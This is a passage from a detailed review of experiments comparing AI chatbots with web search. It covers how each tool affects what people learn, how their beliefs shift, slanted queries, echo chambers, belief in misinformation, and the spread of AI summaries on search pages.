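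In the study, 33.7% of chat users changed their answer, against 32.3% of search users. The difference is 1.4 points, so the interval runs from about −12 to 15 points. At the upper end, roughly 40% of people would change their answer after a chat and 26% after a search; at the lower end, about 27% and 39% would. The study can therefore rule out that chat changes people's answers twice as often as search does, but it can't rule out 1.5 times as often. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 680 people in each group, seven times as many as took part.

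Even that calculation is generous, because some people would have ticked a different box the second time without doing any research. If 20% would have, research would account for only about 13 percentage points of the change in each group, and the uncertainty about the difference between the tools would be as large as the whole effect of using either one. Only eight people in the study switched sides, five in one group and three in the other, which is far too few to compare the groups.

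The four categories also omit which side people moved towards, much as the UK team's analysis of persuasive chatbots did. If the chatbot made vegetarians more convinced and the search engine made meat-eaters more convinced, both would count as "strengthened". To test whether one tool pushes people towards a particular side, the researchers would have to compare the two groups' average ratings of each statement. The categories also don't separate small movements from large ones, since one step towards "strongly agree" counts the same as two.

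### The person or the tool

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen suggest that people's existing views and traits might matter more than which tool they use. Participants who began with strong opinions produced fewer new arguments and reasoned less critically with either tool. Among chat users, those with high intellectual humility (a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong) did worse on both measures than those with low humility. Humility made no visible difference among search users.

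The link with strong opinions is plausible, and the researchers note that it fits earlier work on search. A person who is already sure about school uniforms has less reason to collect arguments or mention the other side. The result for humility is odd, since one would expect people who are open to being wrong to take more from a conversation, but it is probably weak evidence. The researchers defined low and high humility as the bottom and top quarters of the sample, which leaves about 25 chat users in each, and they found no significant evidence that humility changed the effect of the tool. Participants also answered the humility questions at the end, so the session may have influenced their answers.

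The comparison between tools is also stronger evidence than the comparison by strength of opinion. Participants were randomly assigned a tool, so a gap between the tools would have had a clear cause. People with strong opinions may differ from the rest in many other ways, including how much effort they put into a paid writing task.

Effort could also affect the main results. Both measures of learning depend on what people bothered to type, and everyone received £3.39 however much they wrote. A participant might learn six new arguments from a chatbot but list only three. If many did this, the scores would be similar even if one tool had taught more.

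### Who took part, and what they already knew

About 70% of the participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, most of them in South Africa, and only 6% lived in North America. The researchers recruited through Prolific, as the UK team did, and write that the imbalance surprised them. It gives the study some value as a check on the British and American results, since the study also found no difference between chat and search among people in a very different place. But 87% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree and only 3% were over 65, so they were hardly typical South Africans. People with that much education are probably better than most at searching and building an argument, which could hide an advantage that chatbots have for less practised readers.

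The topics may have narrowed the gap further. People have argued about vegetarianism and school uniforms for decades, and most adults already know the main points on each side, so either tool had little to add. The researchers read the logged sessions and found that both tools had given people generally comprehensive information. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the study tested the tools on topics both handle well. On a new or fast-moving controversy, a chatbot might lack recent facts or a search engine might return poor pages, and the quality of the information could differ much more.

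A much smaller experiment, *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), shows how easily a trial can miss a difference that would matter. People who researched a topic with ChatGPT scored lower on a knowledge test than people who used Google, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Judging by the published test statistic, that p-value comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.14. The same figures suggest that the experiment had only a few dozen participants. If so, the gap between the groups was about half a standard deviation, the medium effect that the GESIS researchers had designed their own study to detect.

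## Experiments in which one tool did better

In most of the trials described so far, people rated statements or listed arguments, and chat and search did about equally well. In other experiments, people wrote advice or answered quiz questions with the tool still open, and one tool did better. Web search beat chatbots in the largest series of experiments. Chatbots did better in two others, but the comparison groups in those two read a fixed list of news articles or an official voter guide instead of searching.

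### Advice written after a chat or a search

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun report seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 people. Participants used either a language model or web search to research a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden or lead a healthier life, and then wrote advice on it for a friend.

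Hedrih (2026) describes several of the experiments in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people researched vegetable gardening using ChatGPT or Google. Across the experiments, people who learned from a language model spent less time on their research, said they had learned fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. People who learned from web links wrote longer texts that were less similar to one another.

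Melumad and Yun judged the depth of people's knowledge from what people said about their own learning, ratings by human judges and software analysis of the texts they wrote, rather than from a quiz. Each measure could show a gap even if both groups knew the same amount. People who have read several pages may feel they learned more because they worked harder. If a chatbot gives everyone a similar summary, their texts will also be similar, however well each person understood it.

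As in the GESIS study, what people write also depends on how much effort they make. Melumad and Yun argue that people who get a ready-made summary feel less invested in the advice they write, so a short text could reflect less knowledge or less effort.

#### The same facts in two formats

Melumad and Yun ran a second experiment, with 1,979 people, to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT and Google had given people different information. Each person could type only one query, and everyone got the same results whatever they typed, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still ended up with shallower knowledge by the researchers' measures.

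This is the best evidence that the format matters, because neither group had better facts. But nobody could ask a follow-up question, so it is evidence about summaries and links more than about conversation. In a release from New Mexico State University, Yun says that traditional search forces people to "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize". Both groups typed a single query here, so the difference must have come from what they did with the results.

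In an experiment with about 800 people, Melumad and Yun tested a chatbot that linked to its sources, and its users still did worse than people who searched the web. Only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Because the rest used the tool much as they would have used a chatbot without links, the experiment shows that offering links isn't enough, but not whether reading them would help. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not one of the researchers, told Science News Explores that following the links or checking the facts would give chatbot users some of the benefits of a web search.

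#### How readers rated the advice

In a third experiment, everyone used Google to research a healthier lifestyle, but some saw ordinary links and others saw Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary. Melumad and Yun then showed the resulting advice to new readers, who found the advice from AI Overview users less informative and were less inclined to follow it than the advice from people who saw links. Melumad (2025) presents this result as a drawback of easy answers in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*.

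The readers' ratings show that the difference was large enough for ordinary people to notice, not just software. But the readers rated the text, not the writer's knowledge. A longer text with more specific tips will seem more informative whether its writer knew more or simply tried harder.

#### How large the difference is

The direction of the result is fairly secure, since it was the same in seven experiments with different topics and tools. But with 1,979 people in two equal groups, a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations would be statistically significant, and that is less than half of what researchers usually call small. Statistical significance in experiments this large is therefore little evidence that the difference matters in practice.

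Sample size may also explain why the GESIS study of old debates, with only 194 people, found no difference in new arguments or reasoning. A study that small would probably miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which an experiment with 1,979 people would almost certainly detect.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had 91 university students research whether nanoparticles in sunscreen are safe, using ChatGPT or Google, and then write a recommendation. The ChatGPT users found the work less mentally demanding but justified their recommendations less well. They used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so the quality of its answers may explain some of the gap.

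### Equal agreement with unequal support

None of these experiments measured belief in a disputed claim, so what they imply for beliefs is an inference.

Two people might both give 6 out of 7 to the claim that coal causes more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. One has read several web pages and remembers some figures on air pollution and accidents, while the other remembers only that a chatbot said so. A trial that compares ratings would show no difference between them. If Melumad and Yun are right about depth of learning, many people in the trial's two groups could differ in this way.

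The difference might matter later, when a friend brings up Chernobyl. The first person has an answer, and the second may not. But the second might also trust the chatbot and dismiss the objection, while the first, who knows more about the subject, sees that it has some merit. To find out, researchers would have to show both groups the same counterargument some time afterwards and measure how much each group's beliefs changed.

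The tie in the UK trial and the gap in Melumad and Yun's experiments can both be correct. Luettgau and colleagues measured how strongly people agreed with statements, and people can agree with a statement without having good reasons for it.

### A news chatbot that had seen the quiz

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala found that people learned more about politics with a chatbot. In their experiment, 922 people in the United States and India took part, in English, Spanish or Hindi. They answered questions about a party's policies on an issue before and after looking at news about it in one of four formats.

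The four formats combined two sources of articles with two ways of presenting them. The articles came either from Google News or from "GPT-4o News", in which GPT-4o writes search queries for a news database and ranks the results. People either read the articles as a fixed list or talked about them with a chatbot. The comparison condition was the fixed list from Google News, so nobody in the experiment did a live web search.

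| Format | Knowledge compared with the Google News list (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o News, fixed list | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.22) |
| GPT-4o News, chatbot | 0.41 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| Google News, chatbot | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.51) |

Judging by the spread of the scores, the unit is probably one standard deviation. If so, talking to a chatbot added about a third of a standard deviation whichever source the articles came from, and changing the source made little difference. The chatbot's effect is large compared with those in the UK trial.

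However, the chatbot, which ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, had an unusual advantage because its system prompt contained the quiz questions that the participant had already answered. The prompt instructed it to act as a tutor and guide the person towards more accurate answers without giving them directly. People who read a list had no such guide to what would be on the quiz. The chatbot users also spent more time on the task, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. The result is good evidence that a chatbot given the quiz questions helps people answer them more accurately, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't know what its user will have to answer later.

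Some of the quiz questions are also poor tests of political knowledge. One is about the environmental initiatives that featured in "the 2024 midterm elections", although the United States held a presidential election that year. Such a question tests whether people learned what was in the supplied articles, which is easier with a chatbot that has processed them.

#### The gender gap

The title says that chatbots can widen gender gaps in knowledge, but the results are more complicated. The next table sets the average score of women who read the Google News list at zero and gives the other scores relative to it. The scores are adjusted for age, income, politics and cognitive ability. The group labelled "women" includes a few non-binary people.

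| Format | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, fixed list | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o News, fixed list | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o News, chatbot | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Google News, chatbot | 0.75 | 0.34 |

Men did somewhat better than women with the Google News list, but the gap was not statistically significant. With both chatbots, women gained more than men and moved ahead. Their lead was small with the GPT-4o News chatbot. With the Google News chatbot, it was larger than men's lead with the plain list.

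As a second reason for the warning, the abstract of *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* says that people who used GPT-4o became worse at recognising misinformation, and that the decline was greater among participants who were not men. The published figures don't support both claims. The numbers show that two tables report the same measure, but one labels it "susceptibility" to misinformation and the other labels it "discernment", which is the opposite. If higher scores mean better discernment, chatbot users did get worse, but the decline was among men. If they mean greater susceptibility, women did worse than men, but chatbot users as a whole improved. Until the researchers clear up the labels, the experiment can't serve as evidence that news chatbots make people easier to mislead.

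The quality of the sample is also questionable. About 95% of the Indian participants said they had a master's degree or a doctorate, so either they were unusually well educated or many of them answered carelessly.

### BallotBot and the California voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot during California's November 2024 election and followed people until after the vote. There were ten statewide measures on the ballot, and the state sent voters an official guide of 144 pages. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and drew its answers from this guide. The comparison group read the guide on a web page. Both groups had the same information, so the experiment compared asking questions about a text with reading it.

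The researchers recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three propositions. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage, Proposition 33 would have let local governments expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

#### First wave: a quiz with the source open

In October, participants answered five multiple-choice questions about their proposition, with BallotBot or the guide open on the same page. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide's text on the proposition, and three were in-depth, with answers further on.

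The two groups did equally well on the basic questions. On the in-depth questions, guide readers got 75.7% right, and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval about 11 to 16), a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. BallotBot users made fewer than half as many mistakes on these questions. They also answered each one about seven seconds faster on average, but that difference disappears when the researchers analyse the logarithm of the times, which gives less weight to a few very slow answers.

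This is a large advantage, but people had the source open, so they could answer correctly without learning anything. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions copied and pasted into the chat. Guide readers couldn't easily find the answers with a text search, because the researchers had worded them to prevent that. The first wave shows that a chatbot is a good way to look up a detail in a long document.

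Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot reduced overconfidence, which they define as being highly certain of a wrong answer. On in-depth questions, overconfidence fell from 24.8% to 11.2%. This can be explained by a drop in wrong answers, which fell by almost exactly the same proportion, from 24.3% to 10.6%. That is simpler than Ash and colleagues' explanation that people became better at judging their own performance. BallotBot users who made a mistake seem to have been about as sure of themselves as guide readers who made one.

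#### Second wave: a quiz from memory

About a week later, 1,169 of the participants answered three more questions, this time without BallotBot or the guide. The guide group got 66.2% right, and the BallotBot group scored 0.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval about −3.6 to 3.0). On the same mix of basic and in-depth questions, BallotBot's advantage in the first wave would have been about 9 points, so at most a third of it remained.

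Ash and colleagues conclude that the effects of BallotBot did not persist. Its users may never have learned more, though that wording suggests they did and then forgot it. The first quiz did not test memory because the window was still open, so nobody knows how much either group would have remembered if the researchers had closed it straight away.

The second wave also supports the simpler explanation of overconfidence. Once the two groups made the same number of mistakes, they no longer differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

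Participants also explained in writing how they meant to vote, and a language model scored their reasoning from 1 to 10. The BallotBot group scored 0.17 points lower, with an interval from about −0.38 to 0.04. Ash and colleagues treat this as no difference. The result is equally compatible with a small disadvantage of the kind Melumad and Yun found, about a tenth of a standard deviation at the best estimate.

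Some people had gone back to their source during the week. Those who went back to BallotBot did better on the quiz than other BallotBot users, and those who went back to the guide gave better reasons for their vote than other guide readers. These results are only weak evidence that chatbots teach facts and documents teach reasoning, because people chose whether to return. Those who returned to BallotBot were older than the others and much less likely to be Republicans, so they may also have differed in their interest in the election.

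#### Third wave: turnout and votes

After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. In the guide group, 85% said they had voted on their proposition. The share in the BallotBot group was 0.7 points lower, with an interval from about 5 points lower to 4 points higher, which rules out a large effect on turnout.

The results for vote choice are much less certain, because each proposition had fewer than 270 respondents.

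| Proposition | Effect of BallotBot on voting yes, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 32, minimum wage | 1.0 (−10 to 12) |
| 33, rent control | 8.6 (−5 to 22) |
| 36, drug and theft penalties | 9.0 (−3 to 21) |

Ash and colleagues conclude that BallotBot "did not change voting decisions", but their data can't establish that. All three estimates lean towards yes, and averaging them, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a shift of about 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13. The shift may well be due to chance. But California voters rejected Proposition 32 by 51% to 49%, so even a much smaller shift could decide a close vote. A study would need several thousand respondents to rule out a shift that small.

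### Two early experiments and what has changed since

In *ChatGPT vs. Google*, Xu, Feng and Chen (2023) gave people a set of search tasks. ChatGPT users finished faster than Google users and did about as well overall, but they did worse on the fact-checking tasks. At that time, ChatGPT answered from its training without looking anything up, so users asking about a doubtful claim had no source to check its answer against.

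In one experiment, people who used Jennifer, a chatbot for questions about COVID-19, answered more accurately than people who used a search engine. *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information Access* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes how scientists and health professionals supplied and checked Jennifer's answers. Jennifer was not a large language model like the other chatbots discussed here, and its users' advantage probably came more from the expert-checked answers than from conversation.

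Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link to what they find, so the weakness in fact-checking is a less reliable guide to current tools. But the links help only people who open them, and few of Melumad and Yun's participants did.

Search has also changed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website. Some of those searches were only for a quick fact, such as the time in another city. Even so, the search groups in these experiments opened pages and put the information together themselves, which most Google searches no longer involve.

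### Why these results differ from the ties

BallotBot gives the clearest indication that results depend on what is measured, because Ash and colleagues gave the same people two quizzes. The chatbot group did much better when people had the source open, but the two groups did equally well from memory a week later. A chatbot can therefore be much better for finding an answer without being any better for remembering it. Luettgau and colleagues also found no clear difference when they measured what people believed after finishing their research, which is closer to the second quiz than to the first.

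The quality of the sources probably explains the early results. Jennifer's users had expert-checked answers while the comparison group had the open web, and the ChatGPT users of 2023 had no sources. Taylor and Richey asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. Official figures on these topics are easy to find, and a chatbot's training data contains plenty of accurate material about them. A tie is less surprising when both tools lead to the same facts. But source quality can't explain BallotBot's advantage, because both groups relied on the same guide.

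The type of task may also matter. Writing advice requires people to recall what they have read, organise it and care enough to type it out, while rating a statement only requires them to recognise whether it fits what they have read. Web search had its clearest advantage when people wrote advice. The GESIS participants also wrote, and did equally well with either tool, but that study was too small to settle the question. Researchers could test this by having each person use one of the tools, then both rate statements and write advice. If the two groups agreed in their ratings but differed in their writing, the task would explain the conflicting results better than differences between the studies' participants, topics or models.

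## How the wording of a question steers both search results and chatbot answers

The way people word a question to a search engine or chatbot often reflects what they already believe. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy might type "caffeine health risks", while someone who loves coffee might type "caffeine health benefits", and each will mostly get information that matches their wording.

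Leung and Urminsky (2025) propose that people's beliefs influence how they word their queries, that slanted queries return one-sided results, and that these results leave their beliefs unchanged. They tested this idea in 21 studies with 9,906 participants, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

### From belief to query

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and future crime rates, and wrote a Google query for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated how far each query leaned to one side. The correlation between belief and query, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.13 for both caffeine and crime to 0.24 for the economic impact of coronavirus. It was 0.34 among 713 other people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure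 about.

These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.13 means that beliefs account for less than 2% of the variation in how queries lean, and 0.34 means about 12%. Most queries didn't lean at all, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime to 34% for coronavirus. For caffeine it was 25%, close to the 26% among the 73 caffeine queries that people actually type into Google at least 1,000 times a month.

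Few people seem to slant their queries on purpose. Only 8% of those who chose their own food or drink said they wanted to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the correlation. Some people may not notice or admit this motive, though. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review interview about the research, Urminsky also says the answers would be quite different for hot-button political issues.

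### From query to belief

Leung and Urminsky tested how a slanted query affects beliefs by randomly assigning people one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Any later difference between the groups should come from the query. In the Google experiments, people ran the search themselves, uploaded a screenshot of the results and rated their beliefs. In the ChatGPT experiment, 774 people read an answer that ChatGPT 3.5 had written to one of the same queries.

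| Topic | Gap between opposite queries on Google (Cohen's d) | Gap with ChatGPT 3.5 (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 1.08 | unclear |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 0.50 | not tested |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 0.69 | not tested |

The article reports an effect size of d = 0.1 for caffeine with ChatGPT and a p-value below 0.001, but they can't both be right. With about 190 people per topic, a d of 0.1 would give a p-value of about 0.5, and a p-value below 0.001 would require a d of nearly 0.5. The 0.1 is probably a misprint.

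Most of these effects are more than three times the UK trial's d of about 0.14. However, the table compares groups that used opposite queries, so each effect is the gap between two groups pulled in different directions. In the Google experiment on caffeine, a third group used a balanced query. On a 7-point scale, average belief in caffeine's benefits was 5.06 after the "benefits" query, 4.43 after the balanced one and 3.51 after the "risks" query.

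Such gaps could also come from a demand effect, in which people take the assigned query as a hint about the answer researchers want. Leung and Urminsky tested this by telling 251 people that they were seeing the results of a "benefits", "risks" or balanced query, while showing everyone the same page. The groups' beliefs didn't differ detectably. With about 84 people per group, the test rules out a demand effect as the main explanation for the caffeine result, but it could have missed an effect as small as the one for crime.

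The ChatGPT result is more surprising than the Google one because ChatGPT's answers mentioned the other side. Its answer about the benefits of caffeine, for example, also warned that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Urminsky thinks a caveat at the end isn't enough because people respond to the balance of evidence they read.

The query can also affect what people do. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 students searched Google for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

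### Why these results can't rank the two tools

The table doesn't support a direct comparison between Google and ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT appears to resist a slanted question better on nuclear energy and worse on crime. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to a query, not to a tool, and the Google and ChatGPT results come from separate experiments with separate samples. The tasks also differed, because Google users ran a live search while the ChatGPT group read a prepared text and couldn't ask a follow-up question.

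The gap between search and ChatGPT on crime could easily be due to chance. The gap on nuclear energy is too large to be chance, but it could also come from differences in the samples, dates or tasks, not just the tools. Urminsky calls the results for search and ChatGPT "quite parallel", which is a fair description for gas prices but overstates the similarity on nuclear energy.

The numbers in this table also don't measure accuracy. A tool that gave everyone the same false answer would score zero, because opposite queries would lead to the same belief.

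Two other experiments allow a closer comparison because both were about how thinking abilities change with age. In one, 770 people wrote a query for a search engine the researchers had built. It showed them either the Google results for their query or a mix of results with positive and negative views. In the other, 793 people put a question to one of two chatbots that ran on ChatGPT. The researchers told one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to cover pros and cons and several perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words.

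| Tool | Average belief after narrow results | Average belief after broad results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.58 |

Higher scores on the 7-point scale mean a more positive view of ageing and thinking. Broadening the information had almost the same effect with either tool, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. Nobody randomised people between the tools here either, but the topic was the same and the tasks were more alike.

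Leung and Urminsky describe this as more "belief updating", which goes beyond what they measured. They compared only the ratings people gave after the answer, which show that the broad chatbot left people with more positive beliefs, but not which group's beliefs had changed more. A balanced answer also isn't always more accurate. Urminsky gives the example of a search for where Barack Obama was born, where broader results could include conspiracy websites.

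### How much the query matters in ordinary use

Opposite queries move people's beliefs far apart, but most people don't write slanted queries. Leung and Urminsky tested how people's own queries affect their beliefs in an experiment with 751 people, who rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. One group wrote their own queries, and everyone in the other group searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

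Two people who started one point apart ended up, on average, 0.64 points apart if they used their own queries and 0.55 points apart if they used the balanced one. Leung and Urminsky report a reduction of 0.14, which doesn't match the 0.09 difference between those figures, but either reduction is modest. They also estimated that the slant of the query accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64 link between earlier and later beliefs, or about 7%.

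Slanted queries help preserve beliefs about caffeine, but only a little. People who all used the same balanced query still disagreed more than half as much as they had at the start. Some of them may have paid more attention to results they agreed with. Others may have reasonably decided that one page of search results wasn't enough to overturn what they already knew.

Getting people to correct for their own wording had mixed results. A second search made no detectable difference, but that test had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs cut the gap in beliefs between those who searched for "benefits" and those who searched for "risks" from 1.67 points to 0.87.

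Software can also rewrite the question. When Leung and Urminsky tried Microsoft's Bing search engine with GPT-4 built in, it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. It didn't rewrite every query, and in an experiment with 296 people, opposite queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing had rewritten the query. Rewriting queries would be an easy remedy if that finding holds, but the only Bing experiment listed in the article is the one on caffeine.

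Newer models that search the web for themselves are still swayed by what the user suggests. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave models a wrong hypothesis, then had them search documents that supported the right and wrong answers equally. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the loss varied widely between models. Some models missed contrary evidence when choosing what to retrieve or open, while others opened the right pages and still reached the wrong answer. When the user's hypothesis was correct, accuracy generally improved. Stating a hypothesis outright is a stronger suggestion than typing "caffeine health benefits", and the experiment measured the models' answers, not people's beliefs.

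### An experiment that did randomise the tool

Sharma and colleagues directly compared search with a chatbot, which Leung and Urminsky's work did not do. They randomly assigned 115 Americans to use a search engine (40 people), a GPT-4 chatbot (38) or a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources (37). Each person researched universal health care, student debt or federal funding for sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with immigration authorities), making at least three queries, and then wrote a short essay.

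The researchers labelled each query as favouring the person's existing opinion, opposing it or neutral. They scored each person by subtracting the percentage of opposing queries from the percentage of favourable ones. A person with three favourable queries and two opposing ones would score 20%.

| Measure | Web search | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards own opinion | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
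| Lean of essay towards own opinion | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Attitude change towards own side (6-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Extra agreement with a like-minded article (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chat users wrote more one-sided queries than web searchers, by 0.76 standard deviations with the plain chatbot and 0.60 with the version that had links. People made only three or four queries each, so the difference is about half a query per person. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people express more opinion when they write full sentences to something that answers like a person. One participant, for example, began a question by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy. The share of one-sided queries rose to 43% in a follow-up that instructed the chatbot to take the user's side.

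People can also favour their own side when choosing which articles to open. The search group opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that disagreed. With neutral articles excluded, that is a lean of about 15%, close to the lean in the chat users' queries, although the two percentages are calculated differently. This rough match suggests that chat may partly move existing bias from choosing articles to wording questions, instead of creating a new bias.

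The more one-sided queries had no visible effect on attitudes. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between chat and search is about −0.3 to 0.3 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way. This rules out a large hardening of opinion but not a small one. The essays were equally one-sided in all three groups, perhaps because the chatbot was told to stay neutral and drew on a balanced set of documents.

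The evidence for an echo chamber comes mainly from the next step, when everyone read two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it. Chat users preferred the like-minded article by about a point more than search users did. They also tended to trust it more, but only the chat group with links differed significantly from the search group.

This difference is large and hard to reconcile with the lack of change in attitudes. Search users may have found another opposing article less jarring because they had just read several full articles, including some they disagreed with, but the researchers didn't test this. The study had 115 participants and tested six hypotheses, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

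No direct replication seems to exist. The closest later experiment, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), had people look for live events in a catalogue. Chat users searched less broadly than people who used filters, and they asked for things the catalogue didn't contain about twice as often (1.17 queries against 0.60). The researchers call this an echo chamber because people's queries reflected their assumptions about what was available. The result supports the idea that chat lets people ask for what they expect to find, but a wrong guess about which events are listed is very different from a conviction about health care.

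Chat could be worse than these experiments suggest. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* argues that chatbot users can use follow-up questions to keep steering the answer towards what they prefer. Leung and Urminsky couldn't detect this because each person saw only one answer. Sharma and colleagues' participants could ask follow-ups, but most stopped after three or four queries.

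One-sided web searching doesn't always change beliefs either. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* found that some people with a confirmation bias looked at fewer pages that contradicted their views, but it found no clear difference in how much their beliefs changed.

### Web search can also mislead

Trials that compare chatbots with web search use search as the baseline, but searching can itself mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching for information about a false story can make people more likely to believe it. In five experiments, they showed Americans recent news articles and encouraged or required them to search online before judging whether each was true. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

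In the first experiment, searching raised the share of people who believed a false article from about 30% to 36%. The increase was similar in three more experiments and larger in the fifth, with a Cohen's d between 0.12 and 0.21 across all five. It also appeared when people searched three to six months after publication, when fact-checks should have been easier to find.

Searching raised belief in true articles as well. What matters for knowledge, as in the UK trial, is the gap between the two.

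| Experiment | Change in belief in true articles (percentage points) | Change in belief in false articles (percentage points) | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, separate groups | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 2, same people before and after | 2.1 | 7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3, same people, months later | 4.7 | 6.6 | −1.9 |
| 4, same people, COVID-19 articles | 3.0 | 6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5, separate groups | 15 | 10.7 | about 4 |

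In the two experiments with separate groups, searching made people more likely to believe both true and false articles and, if anything, slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three experiments, people became worse at telling true articles from false ones after searching. Those three had no group that rated the articles twice without searching, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the articles a second time. The evidence that searching raises belief in false news is therefore stronger than any evidence that it makes people worse at judging news overall.

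In their fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser plug-in to record what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of queries were the false article's own headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries that included "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of the queries with "famine" alone did. Searching for the full phrase mostly finds sites that use it, and reliable outlets don't.

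Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a good share of unreliable sources, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with unreliable results misleading people, but doesn't prove it, because the people who wrote better queries may also have been better at judging news.

Searching can also make people trust misinformation less. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, they already doubted the videos before searching, and this study also compared the same people before and after.

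Web search therefore changes beliefs too, and its effect depends on the topic and the query. Suppose belief in a fresh false story rises from 30% to 36% after a search and stays at 30% after a chat. The chatbot would look 6 points better even though it hadn't reduced belief in the story. If belief rose to 36% with both tools, the trial would find no difference between them, even though both had misled people.

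Only a comparison with people who did no research can separate these cases. Taylor and Richey's experiments and the UK trial both included such a group, and in both, people who searched ended up better informed. But neither tested stories only a day or two old, for which a search engine may return little except copies of the original claim.

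## Search pages that already contain an AI answer

In most of the trials described so far, including the one by Luettgau and colleagues, the search group had no AI assistance. But many results pages now open with an AI summary, such as Google's AI Overview, and some chatbots search the web, so someone who uses a search engine may read much the same kind of text as someone who asks a chatbot.

### How often people see and read the summaries

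Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Six in ten said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten said they didn't, and the rest weren't sure. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, so more people probably get AI answers from search pages than from chatbots.

Estimates of how often the summaries appear vary widely. The web analytics firms Similarweb and Semrush put the share at 43% and 48% of Google queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). But when Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, only 13.7% brought up a summary. The choice of queries probably explains much of the gap, since more than half of the trending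 queries were about sport, where summaries were less common than average.

How often AI summaries appeared varied widely with the kind of query. They appeared for 65% of queries that began with a question word, such as "how" or "is", and for under 10% of the rest. They appeared for 3% of two-word queries and 58% of queries with six words or more. The share was 40% for science queries, 27% for health and 7.5% for politics. A list of links is therefore still realistic for a short search about politics, but not for a health question typed out in full.

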